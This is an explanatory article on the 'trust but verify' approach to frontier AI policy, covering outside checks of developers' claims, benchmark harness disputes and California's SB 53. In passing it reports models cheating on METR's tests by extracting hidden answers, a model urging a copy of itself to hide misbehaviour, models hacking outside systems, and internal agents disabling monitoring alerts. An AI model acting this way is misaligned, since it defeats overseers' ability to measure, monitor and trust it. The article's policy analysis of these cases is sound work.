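# "Trust but verify" in frontier AI policy: checking developers' claims, and who has the computing to do it

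## What does "trust but verify" mean in frontier AI policy?

"Trust but verify" is the position that governments should let the companies building the most capable AI systems design their own safety practices, but should make sure that somebody else checks what the companies say about capabilities, risks and safeguards. Its supporters would leave the design to the companies because they know their systems best. The phrase is a Russian saying that Ronald Reagan made famous in arms-control talks with the Soviet Union. It entered AI policy in June 2025 through a report that California's governor had requested, and it shaped SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed later that year.

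### Models, computing and tests

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model's output fits the data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "foundation model" for a general-purpose model that takes a great deal of data and computing to produce and can power many applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these. The report's examples, from March 2025, included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newer models have since overtaken all four, so the set of frontier models keeps changing. Lawmakers who need a fixed boundary usually set it by the amount of computing used in training.

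People in the field call computing power "compute" and measure it in money, chip-hours or floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that make up training. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models grows about fourfold a year. Models also use compute each time they answer a question, and developers have learned to get better answers by letting them use more. A test result therefore depends partly on how much compute the tester could afford.

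An evaluation is a test of a model with a fixed structure, such as a set of exam questions, programming tasks or attempts to get the model's help with a weapon. An audit is broader. The auditor examines a company's systems, records and practices against the company's own claims or a standard, and may run evaluations as part of this work. Verification means establishing whether a claim is true using evidence that does not rest on the claimant's word alone. By this definition, a developer that evaluates its own model and publishes the score has made another claim, not verified anything for anyone else.

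### Five kinds of claim

Developers make claims of at least five kinds. The examples below all come from Bommasani and colleagues.

| Kind | What the developer asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a model can do | OpenAI: o3 reached gold-medal standard on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, with no test-time strategy that people had devised specially for coding |
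| Risk | What harm a model could cause or help to cause | Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and a revision within months might reach the critical level |
| Safeguard | What stands between the model and that harm | Anthropic: it had added protections to Claude Opus 4, since it could not rule out that the model needed them |
| Security | How well the company guards the model itself | Signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024: they would protect unreleased model weights |
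| Process | How the company reaches its decisions | Anthropic: a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction required a higher tier of safeguards, "ASL-3" |

These kinds of claims differ in how much an outsider can check alone. Anyone with an account can test a released model on programming problems, but using the model doesn't reveal who inside the company can copy its weights. Bommasani and colleagues list insider-threat detection and access controls among the practices that leading developers may or may not have in place. The claims also depend on one another. Anthropic's ASL-3 rule takes effect only if the company's tests detect the dangerous ability, so a capability result that is too low would leave the safeguard off even though the company had followed its process.

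### From missiles to models

The saying "trust but verify" is probably not as old as Reagan believed. Vladimir Dal's nineteenth-century collection of Russian proverbs has nothing like it. It seems to have first appeared as a set phrase in the Soviet press in 1938, when *Pravda* used a version of it to describe how the Communist Party should manage its officials. Suzanne Massie, a writer on Russian culture, taught it to Reagan in the 1980s. By December 1987, he had used it in most of his recent speeches on arms control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit*.

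That month he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy both countries' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Reagan (1987) repeated the maxim in his *Remarks on Signing* the treaty, and the audience laughed when Gorbachev complained that he did so at every meeting. Reagan then explained how the two countries would verify compliance. Soviet inspectors would live in the United States and American inspectors in the Soviet Union, and there would be several other forms of on-site inspection.

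The analogy with AI is loose. The treaty bound two governments, which counted each other's missiles and could each withdraw if refused an inspection. In AI policy, a government, or a researcher with no official standing, checks a private company that has no matching right to inspect the checker. Much of what needs checking is also harder to check than a number of missiles, because it concerns how software will behave in untested situations.

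Researchers began to work on that problem before the slogan was applied to it. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) objected that more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether the organisations lived up to them. The group, drawn from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google, proposed that developers should instead make "verifiable claims", statements that could turn out to be false and whose likelihood other people could judge from evidence and argument. This standard is deliberately looser than that of formal verification, a branch of computer science that seeks mathematical proof.

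"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommended ten mechanisms in three categories. The institutional mechanisms were audits by third parties with privileged access to confidential material, "red team" exercises in which people play the attacker, bounties for finding bias or safety flaws, and the sharing of incidents between companies. The software mechanisms were audit trails (records of how a system was built and used), interpretability (methods for working out why a model gives the output it does) and privacy-preserving machine learning, which lets people train or examine a model without exposing the data or, with some techniques, the model. The hardware mechanisms were secure areas on AI chips, precise measurement of the compute a project uses, and computing power for academics.

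That last item brought the supply of computing into the argument. Brundage and colleagues reasoned that if checking a claim takes a good deal of computing, whoever owns the computing decides which claims get checked. They held this view with some caution, because running a model takes far less computing than training it, so a checker may not need anything like the developer's resources. But some models had already grown too large for a single machine, and a checker may have to run a model many times to establish one fact about it. They concluded that government funding bodies should fund substantially more computing for academic researchers, so that the researchers could test industry's claims.

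OpenAI, which employed two of the paper's five lead authors, said in its summary that it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms. The paper left open who should pay for audits and conceded that some important claims cannot be verified. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* traces the field of AI verification to this paper and applies Reagan's phrase to checks between the two rival states. Amodo builds verification hardware and benefits if the field is seen as important, but the ten mechanisms do cover most of what people have proposed since.

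### The veto and the working group

California took up the question through SB 1047, a failed bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of large models to submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm. Developers would also have had to be able to turn those models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill also covered companies that supply computing for training, and it would have set up a state Board of Frontier Models. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

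Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing used to develop them. He thought this would give the public "a false sense of security", since a smaller specialised model might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that California might have to act without Congress, but he wanted any law to rest on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading.

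On the same day, in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), he turned to three people for help with that analysis: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Wiener, in a press release from the California State Senate, called the veto a missed opportunity and said that he looked forward to working with the group the following year. The three published a draft in March 2025 and the final California Report on 17 June. It takes no side on any particular bill and sets out eight principles instead:

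1. Targeted rules should balance the technology's benefits against its material risks.
2. Policymakers should draw on many sorts of evidence, including modelling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing as well as harm that has already happened.
3. Early choices matter, because later technology and policy inherit them.
4. Policy can protect consumers, use industry's expertise and reward good safety practice at once, provided that independent parties can check safety claims.
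5. More transparency can improve accountability, competition and public trust.
6. Whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information-sharing are the main instruments for getting it.
7. Governments should collect reports of harm after a model's release.
8. The thresholds that decide whom a rule covers should follow from the rule's purpose, and governments should be able to revise them.

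The eighth principle only partly addresses Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, because Bommasani and colleagues consider thresholds, including those based on compute, imperfect but necessary. The "trust but verify" approach rests on the fourth, fifth and sixth principles.

Bommasani and colleagues justify independent checking with the example of oil companies, whose own scientists accurately forecast global warming while the companies told the public that the matter was uncertain. They do not ascribe the same motives to AI developers, but they argue that a company that profits from a technology and holds the best evidence of its dangers should not be the only one to interpret that evidence. They still want regulators to use what the company knows, which is the "trust" in the phrase.

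Transparency provides the material to check, but developers disclosed little in 2025. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on what they made public. Their average scores were 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for what they did to reduce those risks, and 15 percent for the effects of their models once in use. Bommasani and colleagues call for more disclosure about training data, safety practices, security, testing before release and downstream impact, but they do not treat disclosure as sufficient. A published safety document shows what the company claims, and someone still has to check whether those claims are true.

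For that they turn to third-party evaluation. They distinguish outside evaluators from the developer's own staff and from contractors the developer pays. Outside evaluators, they argue, number in the thousands, have more varied backgrounds, and have no commercial ties to the company. They see permission as the chief obstacle. Most leading models are open to the public in some form, but companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw may lose their account or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, which would protect good-faith testing in the way that security researchers are already protected. This would remove the legal threat but would not fund any tests, so the obstacle that Brundage and colleagues pointed to in 2020 would remain.

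### The evidence dilemma

The usual argument for relying on disclosure and checking, rather than simply laying down safety rules, is the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) is a Carnegie report published on 10 November 2026, with Scott Singer as lead writer and eleven further co-authors. In its account of the dilemma, AI changes so fast that a government that acts too early may entrench policies that do not work, while one that waits may leave society open to serious harm. The danger of waiting has become more concrete since the California Report. *Trust but Verify* notes that models have now found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

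Their solution is to write laws that first produce evidence. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, they would design and carry out their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies would verify the companies' claims about the risks and about how well the practices work. Later laws could then build on the results. This gives government a larger role than it has in the California Report, which relied mainly on independent researchers for verification.

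The argument is reasonable, but it depends on public bodies being able to check what companies disclose. If they lack the staff, access or computing to do so, lawmakers are left with the companies' own evidence and the dilemma remains. The Carnegie report is also an account of the approach by people who helped design it, since Singer was a lead writer of the California Report and Cuéllar was one of its three leaders. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, has gone to OpenAI. The Carnegie report nonetheless acknowledges that SB 53 is only a first step. It says California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI systems will fully automate AI research.

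## Why not take developers' claims on trust?

The argument for checking developers' claims has four premises:

1. Developers know more about their models than anyone else does.
2. They gain when other people believe favourable claims.
3. When a claim is wrong, people outside the company suffer much of the harm.
4. Those people cannot find the error without help.

If all four are true, a government that takes developers at their word will sometimes act on false information without knowing it. This can happen even if nobody lies. A company can honestly pick the test that suits its model best, or overlook a fault in its own product, and leave outsiders just as misinformed.

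### How well the premises hold

Before a model's release, its developer knows much more about it than outsiders, who usually cannot use the model or read the internal test results. This advantage shrinks after release. Bommasani and colleagues want outside testers partly because they doubt that developers alone can fully understand the risks of a technology that people are adopting so quickly. A developer can even be slower than its victims to learn what its systems have done. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who helped set up the US government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company, points out that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had contained an intrusion into its systems five days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. This example weakens the premise that developers know best, but it is not a reason to trust their claims.

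Most of the evidence that companies gain from favourable claims, and sometimes act on that incentive, comes from older industries. By the 1950s researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. Cigarette makers' own research confirmed the danger, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. When the US government introduced a warning label in 1966, they lobbied to keep it to a single line. Lawsuits eventually exposed the internal documents. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200–240 billion over the first 25 years.

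The oil industry's public doubts about global warming followed the same pattern. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down the risks to the climate, six months after an engineer had warned its own task force that warming could halt world economic growth.

These histories show that a company may hide strong evidence of harm, but not how often companies do so, because Bommasani and colleagues picked them to illustrate failure. The researchers also note that many AI companies have themselves called for transparency.

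AI developers' incentives are also more complicated than a cigarette maker's. A developer wants high scores on tests of useful skills. It has some reason to want low scores on tests of dangerous skills, because a high score may oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release. But a dangerous skill can also be a selling point. The opening paragraph of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, lists a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A reader who wants to discount a developer's claims for bias therefore first has to work out the direction of the bias.

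Developers also have a reason not to exaggerate, because a company that is caught doing so will find it harder to sell its next model. But this only discourages exaggeration in claims that someone can check. Bommasani and colleagues expect honest developers to benefit from a system that confirms their claims.

The premise about harm to outsiders is strong for some claims and weak for others. If a developer inflates a model's score on a puzzle test, this mostly harms customers, who can try the model before buying much of it. An error about safeguards or dangerous abilities can hurt people who have never used the product. Bommasani and colleagues contrast AI with seat belts and tobacco, where individuals could do a lot to reduce their own risk. Nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole. In the summer of 2026, it emerged that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked other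 organisations' systems during tests.

The tobacco and oil cases give the least support to the premise that outsiders cannot find errors unaided. Medical researchers did not need cigarette makers' permission to compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers, and academic climate projections agreed with the oil companies' private ones. Independent evidence existed, but the companies drowned it out. With AI, outsiders may be unable to produce such evidence at all. OpenAI reported that Astra had an error rate of 4.2 percent on an internal test of "hallucination", a model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy looked for details in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards, and found that it did not even give the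 number of test items. Without such details, nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test.

Readers can question other claims with almost no expertise. OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". In the same announcement, it reported that Astra scored 61.2 on a general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7.

The four premises are all true at once mainly for claims about risks, safeguards, security and unreleased models. Outsiders can do much of the work of checking a released model's everyday abilities, although a correct number can still mislead them.

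### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, first had about 500 members of the public play, and people could solve every game. It scores models on how few actions they need compared with a typical person who finished the same level.

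When OpenAI released Astra, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for it on the same day, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The difference came almost entirely from the harness, the software around the model. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, so Astra could reuse its earlier work. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Four of those levels are shown below.

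| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory intact and its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result in the Standard harness. The 99.9 percent run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The comparison table in OpenAI's announcement included only Astra's higher score, beside 7.8 percent for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In a footnote, the company explained that it had run Astra with its own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance". Sol's score came from the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7 percent. That is still a large improvement, and it is the fair comparison, as TNW pointed out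 after printing the mismatched scores in its launch coverage. Claude Opus 5 would also have scored higher with a better harness, since it cleared every level with one that Nvidia built.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for its choice, and had made it before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes Sol's poor result to two settings in the official harness. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings to match its products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

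I would be wrong to call either harness the true one, because people want different things from the score.

A buyer choosing between models needs them all tested under the same conditions. Someone who wants to know what Astra does inside OpenAI's products learns more from the Provider Adapter. A regulator worried about a dangerous ability should want the best result anyone can get from the model, and Nvidia's work on Claude suggests getting it may require a harness the developer never tried.

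The check worked because the foundation kept some of its games private, ran the model both ways and published the costs. Even so, readers can easily lose track of the test conditions. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6 at 99.95 percent and GPT-5.6 at 7.78 percent in the same column, although the first figure matches the Provider Adapter result and the second comes from the Standard harness.

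Other numbers in the Astra announcement changed after publication. Fortune compared archived copies and found five altered figures, according to TNW. Astra's listed hallucination rate went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. Claude Fable 5.1's listed score on a set of very hard mathematics problems went from 87.8 percent to 78 and finally to 83. Not every change favoured OpenAI. The company told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points from run to run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI data company Snorkel AI said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure, which would take very little effort.

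Mismatched comparisons have continued. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it claimed a 5.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* noted that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Claude's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine in which a fallback model was used. The two models also ran at different effort settings. It is hard to say which company the mismatch helped.

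### One set of test runs, three time horizons

The testing organisation METR (2026) had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

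Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Elsewhere, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored these attempts.

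| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. It is also an extrapolation far beyond any task Sol attempted, since the longest take a person about a day. The compromise of leaving the cheating out removed all the data for several of the long tasks from which METR learns most about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide.

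METR's usual rule is useful for estimating how much work Sol will do within the rules, but it may understate what Sol could do if it tried to solve the tasks properly. Counting cheating as success may overstate Sol's ability, because finding the answer to a long programming task does not show that the model could have written the program. The prompts and the wording of the tasks may also affect how often a model cheats. METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. Even so, a company could have quoted 270 hours to advertise Sol or 11.3 hours to play down its risks, and either figure would have been a real result.

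Like OpenAI, METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell short of "Critical", the top level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. But METR had no reliable measurement of its own, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had given it. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if METR had relied only on its own tests.

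### Claims that carry their own proof

Outsiders can check some mathematical claims without trusting the developer. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and the company published the solutions with machine-checkable proofs. Such proofs use a formal language that lets a computer program test whether each step follows from the previous ones. Taylor notes that anyone can download the proofs and verify them in minutes.

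A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the developer says. If the proof is in ordinary mathematical prose, a specialist has to read it line by line, so AI can produce such proofs much faster than people can check them.

Even a correct proof can confirm only part of a developer's claim. OpenAI says that Astra "helped establish" a result about prime numbers. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced the figure to 240. The new result reduces it to 186. A reader with the right training can check the bound from the published proof, but not how much of the work Astra did or how many other problems it failed to solve. OpenAI also published an abridged record of Astra's reasoning, which helps readers judge how much it contributed, though the company chose what to leave out.

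Taylor calls the growing gap between what AI can do and what people can check "verification asymmetry". He thinks checking works in mathematics but lags in engineering, biotechnology and defence. Safety claims mostly resemble the harder cases. No one has a formal proof that a model will refuse to help with a weapon, so a tester has to try many requests and can never try them all.

### Promises too vague to break

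Developers also make claims about their own conduct, especially in their frontier AI frameworks, where they explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process.

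Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so an impossible standard is not the only reason for the low scores. All twelve scored below 25 percent on saying how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

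The wording of the frameworks matters more here than the totals. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. Several measured their risks relative to their competitors' risks, so standards could slip across the industry without any company departing from its framework. Brundage and colleagues had asked in 2020 for claims that could turn out to be false, but a promise to consider a pause hardly can. Even an auditor with full access to the company would struggle to show that it had broken such a promise. This is a particular problem for "trust but verify", which lets companies write the commitments that others will check them against.

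The grades should be read with some caution. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement and that low marks may be natural in such a young field. One of the graders, Siméon Campos, also led the earlier work that their standard came from. Other groups have graded developers too, including the Future of Life Institute, whose AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators and covers safety practices beyond the frameworks.

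### When developers report against themselves

The case for trust is stronger than these examples suggest, because developers have disclosed many failures that outsiders would probably have missed. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including a model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. When it launched Astra, it reported that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported that the new models more often left out known obstacles when describing their work, and that their resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, had at first got worse. The newsletter writer thezvi, a frequent critic of OpenAI's safety plans, quotes both admissions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and gives the company credit for reporting them plainly.

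METR took the disclosures about Sol as a good sign, because if OpenAI's monitoring could catch a model cheating and hiding it, it would probably catch worse tendencies too. But METR expects such disclosures to become less reassuring. If the monitoring catches less misbehavior in future models, they may have improved, or they may have learned to evade it. An outsider could not tell which from a test before release, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

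Outside tests have sometimes supported developers' conclusions. Besides its finding on Sol, METR judged an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be a low-risk step up from its predecessors. METR did both evaluations under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve what it published. METR says it changed none of its conclusions about Sol as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees and the freedom to publish without the companies' editorial control, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*.

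This evidence can't show how often developers' claims are wrong, because the claims that were checked are not a random sample. Outsiders check a claim when it is well known, the test is public, the developer invites them in, or a victim notices something wrong. Journalists are more likely to write about a misleading score than an accurate one, which makes developers look worse. Developers choose which evaluators see an unreleased model, and this may make their claims look more reliable. The record includes very few claims about security or internal tests.

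The argument for verification holds if there is a real chance of serious mistakes that outsiders would miss, even if nobody knows how often developers' claims are wrong. Deciding how much to spend on verification is harder, because it requires an estimate of that error rate. Getting one would mean checking every claim in a random sample, including claims that the companies would rather keep private.

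## What do current laws require developers to prove, and what do they leave on trust?

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws provide for fines and require companies to state how they manage catastrophic risk, but a developer can release a model in any of these states without first proving its claims to anyone outside the company. A false claim has consequences only if somebody finds out, and under these laws an employee, a victim or a state lawyer is more likely to do so than an inspector. European regulators have stronger powers to investigate.

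### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training by the developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties, and all of the fines, apply only to large developers.

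Each company determines for itself whether it is above SB 53's compute threshold. The law does not make developers register or publish how much compute they used, so a regulator who suspected a miscount would have to estimate the figure from outside or obtain the training records. An employee with access to those records could check the figure directly. Anticipating this difficulty, the legislature told California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

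### Documents that anyone can read

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

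Anyone can check that a framework exists and covers the ten subjects, but outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether the company follows it. If a company promises in its framework that managers will review the safeguards before each release, the model's users cannot tell whether the review took place. An employee might know, and the attorney general could find out by obtaining the minutes.

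SB 53 also lets the developer decide what to promise. One of the ten subjects is the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but the developer only has to describe its approach. A company that used no outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so. Since a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise little. Phrases such as "may consider", which Stelling and colleagues found throughout the frameworks they graded, are now legally safer than firm commitments.

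The second public document is a transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic contents are easy to provide: a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. They can put all of this in a system card.

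Outside testers can check part of such a report by trying to get dangerous help from the released model. But they may not be able to repeat the developer's own tests, because a summary doesn't have to include the number of test items, the prompts or the harness. A report could meet every requirement of SB 53 and still be as hard to check as OpenAI's hallucination score for Astra.

A company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps to itself or shares mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it. This gap is significant because one of the two OpenAI models involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

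SB 53 also allows developers to black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could recover the missing text during that time, but the law does not appoint anyone to check routinely that the redactions were justified.

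### Reports that only the state sees

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Only officials with a specific need to know may read them, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

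SB 53 requires the office to review the incident reports that developers send it, but not these summaries. It also does not give the office power to demand the underlying test results or to test a model. An official could compare a summary with earlier ones, or with the company's public framework, and notice a contradiction. If a summary were consistent but wrong, probably only the staff who did the assessment would notice.

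All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. SB 53 counts four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
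- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The threshold for "catastrophic" is also high. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, and it must result from a model helping with weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. If someone stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft.

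The Hugging Face attack is also hard to fit into these categories. It caused no known deaths or injuries, so it would probably qualify only if the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. A better fit is OpenAI's disclosure in October 2026 that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Even then, the developer is the first to judge whether the episode showed a materially higher risk.

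The victim of an attack may discover an incident that the developer has missed or concealed, as Hugging Face did, and members of the public can also file reports. But when a model deceives its developer's internal monitors, there may be no outside victim to notice. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, using only anonymised and aggregated information.

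### Employees, false statements and fines

SB 53 relies heavily on whistleblowers, because many false answers would be visible only to staff. Developers may not prevent a "covered employee" from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, but does not have to be right. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

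An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once they show that their disclosure contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. This protection is strong, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a falsified test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

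SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. These bans are the part of the law closest to a test of truth, but they don't cover ordinary claims about capabilities, such as OpenAI's mismatched comparison of ARC-AGI-3 scores, which had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

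The ban also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. This fairly protects honest mistakes, but it probably also protects a good deal of selective reporting. For example, a developer that quoted only the lowest of METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol could plausibly defend its choice. To rebut that defense, the attorney general would need internal messages or test results showing that the company knew the figure was misleading.

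Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. In November 2025, the attorney general's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

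### Auditors without a compulsory audit

A version of California's SB 53 summarised by the bill tracker LegiPlex required annual audits by independent third parties, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. The final law requires developers to describe any use of outside assessors and keeps a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

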